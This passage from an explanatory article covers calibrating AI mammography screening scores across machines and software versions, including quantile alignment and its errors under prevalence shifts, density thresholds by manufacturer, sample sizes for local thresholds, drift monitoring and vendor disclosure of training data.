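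They also simulated a software update by sharpening the images partway through a series of exams. The method realigned the scores every week, using the previous two weeks' exams, and the balance recovered quickly. Artificial sharpening is simpler than a real update, which may also change contrast and noise. At sites with several machines, they recommend aligning each machine's scores separately, so that an update to one doesn't disturb the others.

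### Differences between the women

Quantile mapping assumes that any difference between two sets of scores comes from the machines. It makes the model flag the same share of exams on each machine, even when the women scanned on one of them have more cancer.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% at a screening clinic with 9 cancers per 1,000 women. It flags 5.7% of exams there. The hospital then uses it in a diagnostic clinic where 102 women per 1,000 have cancer, on a machine that doesn't shift the scores at all. The model should flag 12.7% of these exams:

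0.102 × 0.80 + 0.898 × 0.05 = 0.127.

Alignment would lower the scores as if the machine had inflated them, bringing the share of high scores back to 5.7%. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 50%, and the model would flag about 51 of the 102 cancers among 1,000 women instead of 82.

The error is much smaller between screening programmes, where cancers are so rare that they hardly affect the overall distribution of scores. If the new clinic has 5 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 9, alignment raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.3%. When the new prevalence is known, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference set to match it before aligning.

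Differences in age or breast density can distort alignment even when cancer rates are similar, because they affect all women's scores. If healthy women with dense breasts tend to get higher scores, a clinic that screens more of them will have higher scores on any machine, and alignment will remove part of that difference.

Density measurement faces the same problem. The density percentiles that AuntMinnieEurope reported on come from Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues (2025), in *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images*, published in European Radiology. They ran one density program on raw images from three Belgian screening centres and calculated the density that marks off the densest tenth of women on each manufacturer's machine:

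| Manufacturer | Women | Threshold for the densest 10% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 2,083 | 16.1% | 15.5% to 17.0% |
| GE | 531 | 13.6% | 12.5% to 15.0% |
| Hologic | 244 | 13.8% | 11.1% to 17.1% |

If a programme offered extra screening to every woman with a breast density above 16.1%, fewer than a tenth of the women imaged on GE machines would qualify. Multiplying the densities by a constant, or adding a constant to them, would not fully correct the difference between manufacturers, because the relationship between their measurements was close to a straight line at low densities but not at high ones, where the threshold lies.

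The method requires the three groups of women to be alike. Wagner and colleagues argue that they were, because the centres lie within 50 km of one another and outside large cities. Yet 64% of the women imaged on Hologic were in their sixties, compared with 45% for Siemens and GE. Breasts usually become less dense with age, so some of the difference could be due to the women's age rather than the machine, although the researchers cite evidence that density changes little after 50. The Hologic threshold also depends on only about 24 women above it, and its interval includes the Siemens value. The evidence for a difference between Siemens and GE is stronger.

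### Exams needed for a local threshold

A hospital can use scores alone to estimate how many exams a threshold will flag, but it also needs confirmed diagnoses to estimate how many cancers the threshold will find.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that 250 exams from a new machine were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and that results were near-optimal and stable with 500 new exams and 1,000 reference exams. But their threshold flagged nearly a fifth of healthy images. A threshold that flags 5% of exams is harder to set, because only about 12 of 250 exams would score above it.

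| Aim | Data | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Restore balanced sensitivity and specificity | Scores from the new machine and a reference set | 250 to 500 new exams, 1,000 reference exams |
| Estimate a 5% flag rate to within 1 percentage point | Scores from the new machine | 1,800 exams |
| Estimate an 80% sensitivity to within 8 points | Scores of women with confirmed cancer | 100 cancers |
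| Estimate an 80% sensitivity to within 5 or 6 points | Scores of women with confirmed cancer | 200 cancers |

The last three rows were calculated from 95% confidence intervals. The calculations assume the exams are a random sample from one machine running one software version. If a sample mixes versions 1.7 and 1.8, as the first Scottish calibration apparently did, the resulting threshold may suit neither version.

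Collecting cancers takes much longer than collecting exams. NHS Grampian found 450 cancers at screening in three years, so collecting 200 would take about 16 months. By then, the machines may have had another update. In practice, a hospital can set a provisional threshold from a few weeks of scores, keep human readers in charge of recalls, and check sensitivity as diagnoses arrive. It should test the threshold on different exams from those used to choose it.

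De Vries and colleagues doubt that many centres have the data or expertise to do this alone. They propose a national framework with representative datasets. A small clinic could also reasonably pool exams from other sites that use the same machine model and software version.

### Shifts that monitoring can detect

The simplest check is to plot the share of exams that the AI flags, separately for each machine and software version. If a machine's flag rate rose from 10% to 30%, a change like the Scottish one, 50 exams would contain about 15 flags instead of 5, which would very rarely happen by chance. Each Grampian machine handled roughly 300 exams a month on average, so staff could have noticed the jump within a week. A change from 10% to 13%, about the size of the difference between manufacturers with Transpara, would take several hundred exams to confirm.

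The radiologists' recall rate is a useful control. If the AI flags many more women but the radiologists don't recall more, a change in the images is the more likely explanation. If both rates rise, the mix of women being screened may have changed. This comparison becomes less reliable once radiologists see the AI's scores, because the scores may influence their decisions.

Monitoring scores alone can't identify the cause of a shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes score alignment as a way to detect prevalence shift by checking whether new scores differ from the reference scores. A software update would also produce a difference, so a positive result could mean either a prevalence shift or an update. The later method from Roschewitz and colleagues compares image features as well as scores. It was designed to distinguish the two causes,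 but it can confuse a new machine with a new group of women.

A model's ranking can get worse while its flag rate stays the same. Suppose an update makes faint calcifications harder for the model to detect but makes some healthy tissue look more suspicious. The model could still flag 10% of women, but with fewer cancers among them. Only diagnoses would reveal this, and in England some interval cancers appear almost three years after the exam. A hospital can detect part of the problem sooner by counting how many of the cancers that human readers find had low AI scores.

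Automatic correction therefore carries a risk. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can look for other causes. They also note that changing a medical device's output after release raises regulatory questions. Developers can agree a "change protocol" with regulators in advance that sets out which adjustments the software may make and how people will oversee them.

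### Disclosure of supported machines

Both Mia and ProFound AI had a CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European Union rules. iCAD had licensed ProFound AI for all three kinds of machine in the Swiss comparison, but the screening programme and its radiologists did not initially know that Philips exams received much lower scores. iCAD had published no detailed description of its training data, and the researchers learned from an executive which manufacturers were the main ones in it.

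Support for a machine can mean only that the software will process its images. In the Swiss study, a seventh site's machine could not work with ProFound AI until September 2023, so the researchers left out its 4,256 exams. A hospital will easily notice that kind of incompatibility, but it gets no such warning when a Philips exam goes through normally and comes back with a score of 3.

The preset threshold in Scotland would have flagged almost half of the healthy women, although DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, an online guide last updated in July 2026, states that AI does not generally increase false positives. That statement may be true of products with suitable thresholds, especially when radiologists make the final decision.

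Blum and colleagues ask developers to disclose which machines and which groups of women supplied their training data. A buyer would also need calibration details for each machine model and software version, including how many cancers the developer used, the threshold it chose, and the resulting sensitivity and flag rate. The distribution of scores among ordinary screening exams would be especially useful because a hospital could compare it with the scores from its own first few hundred exams before relying on the product.
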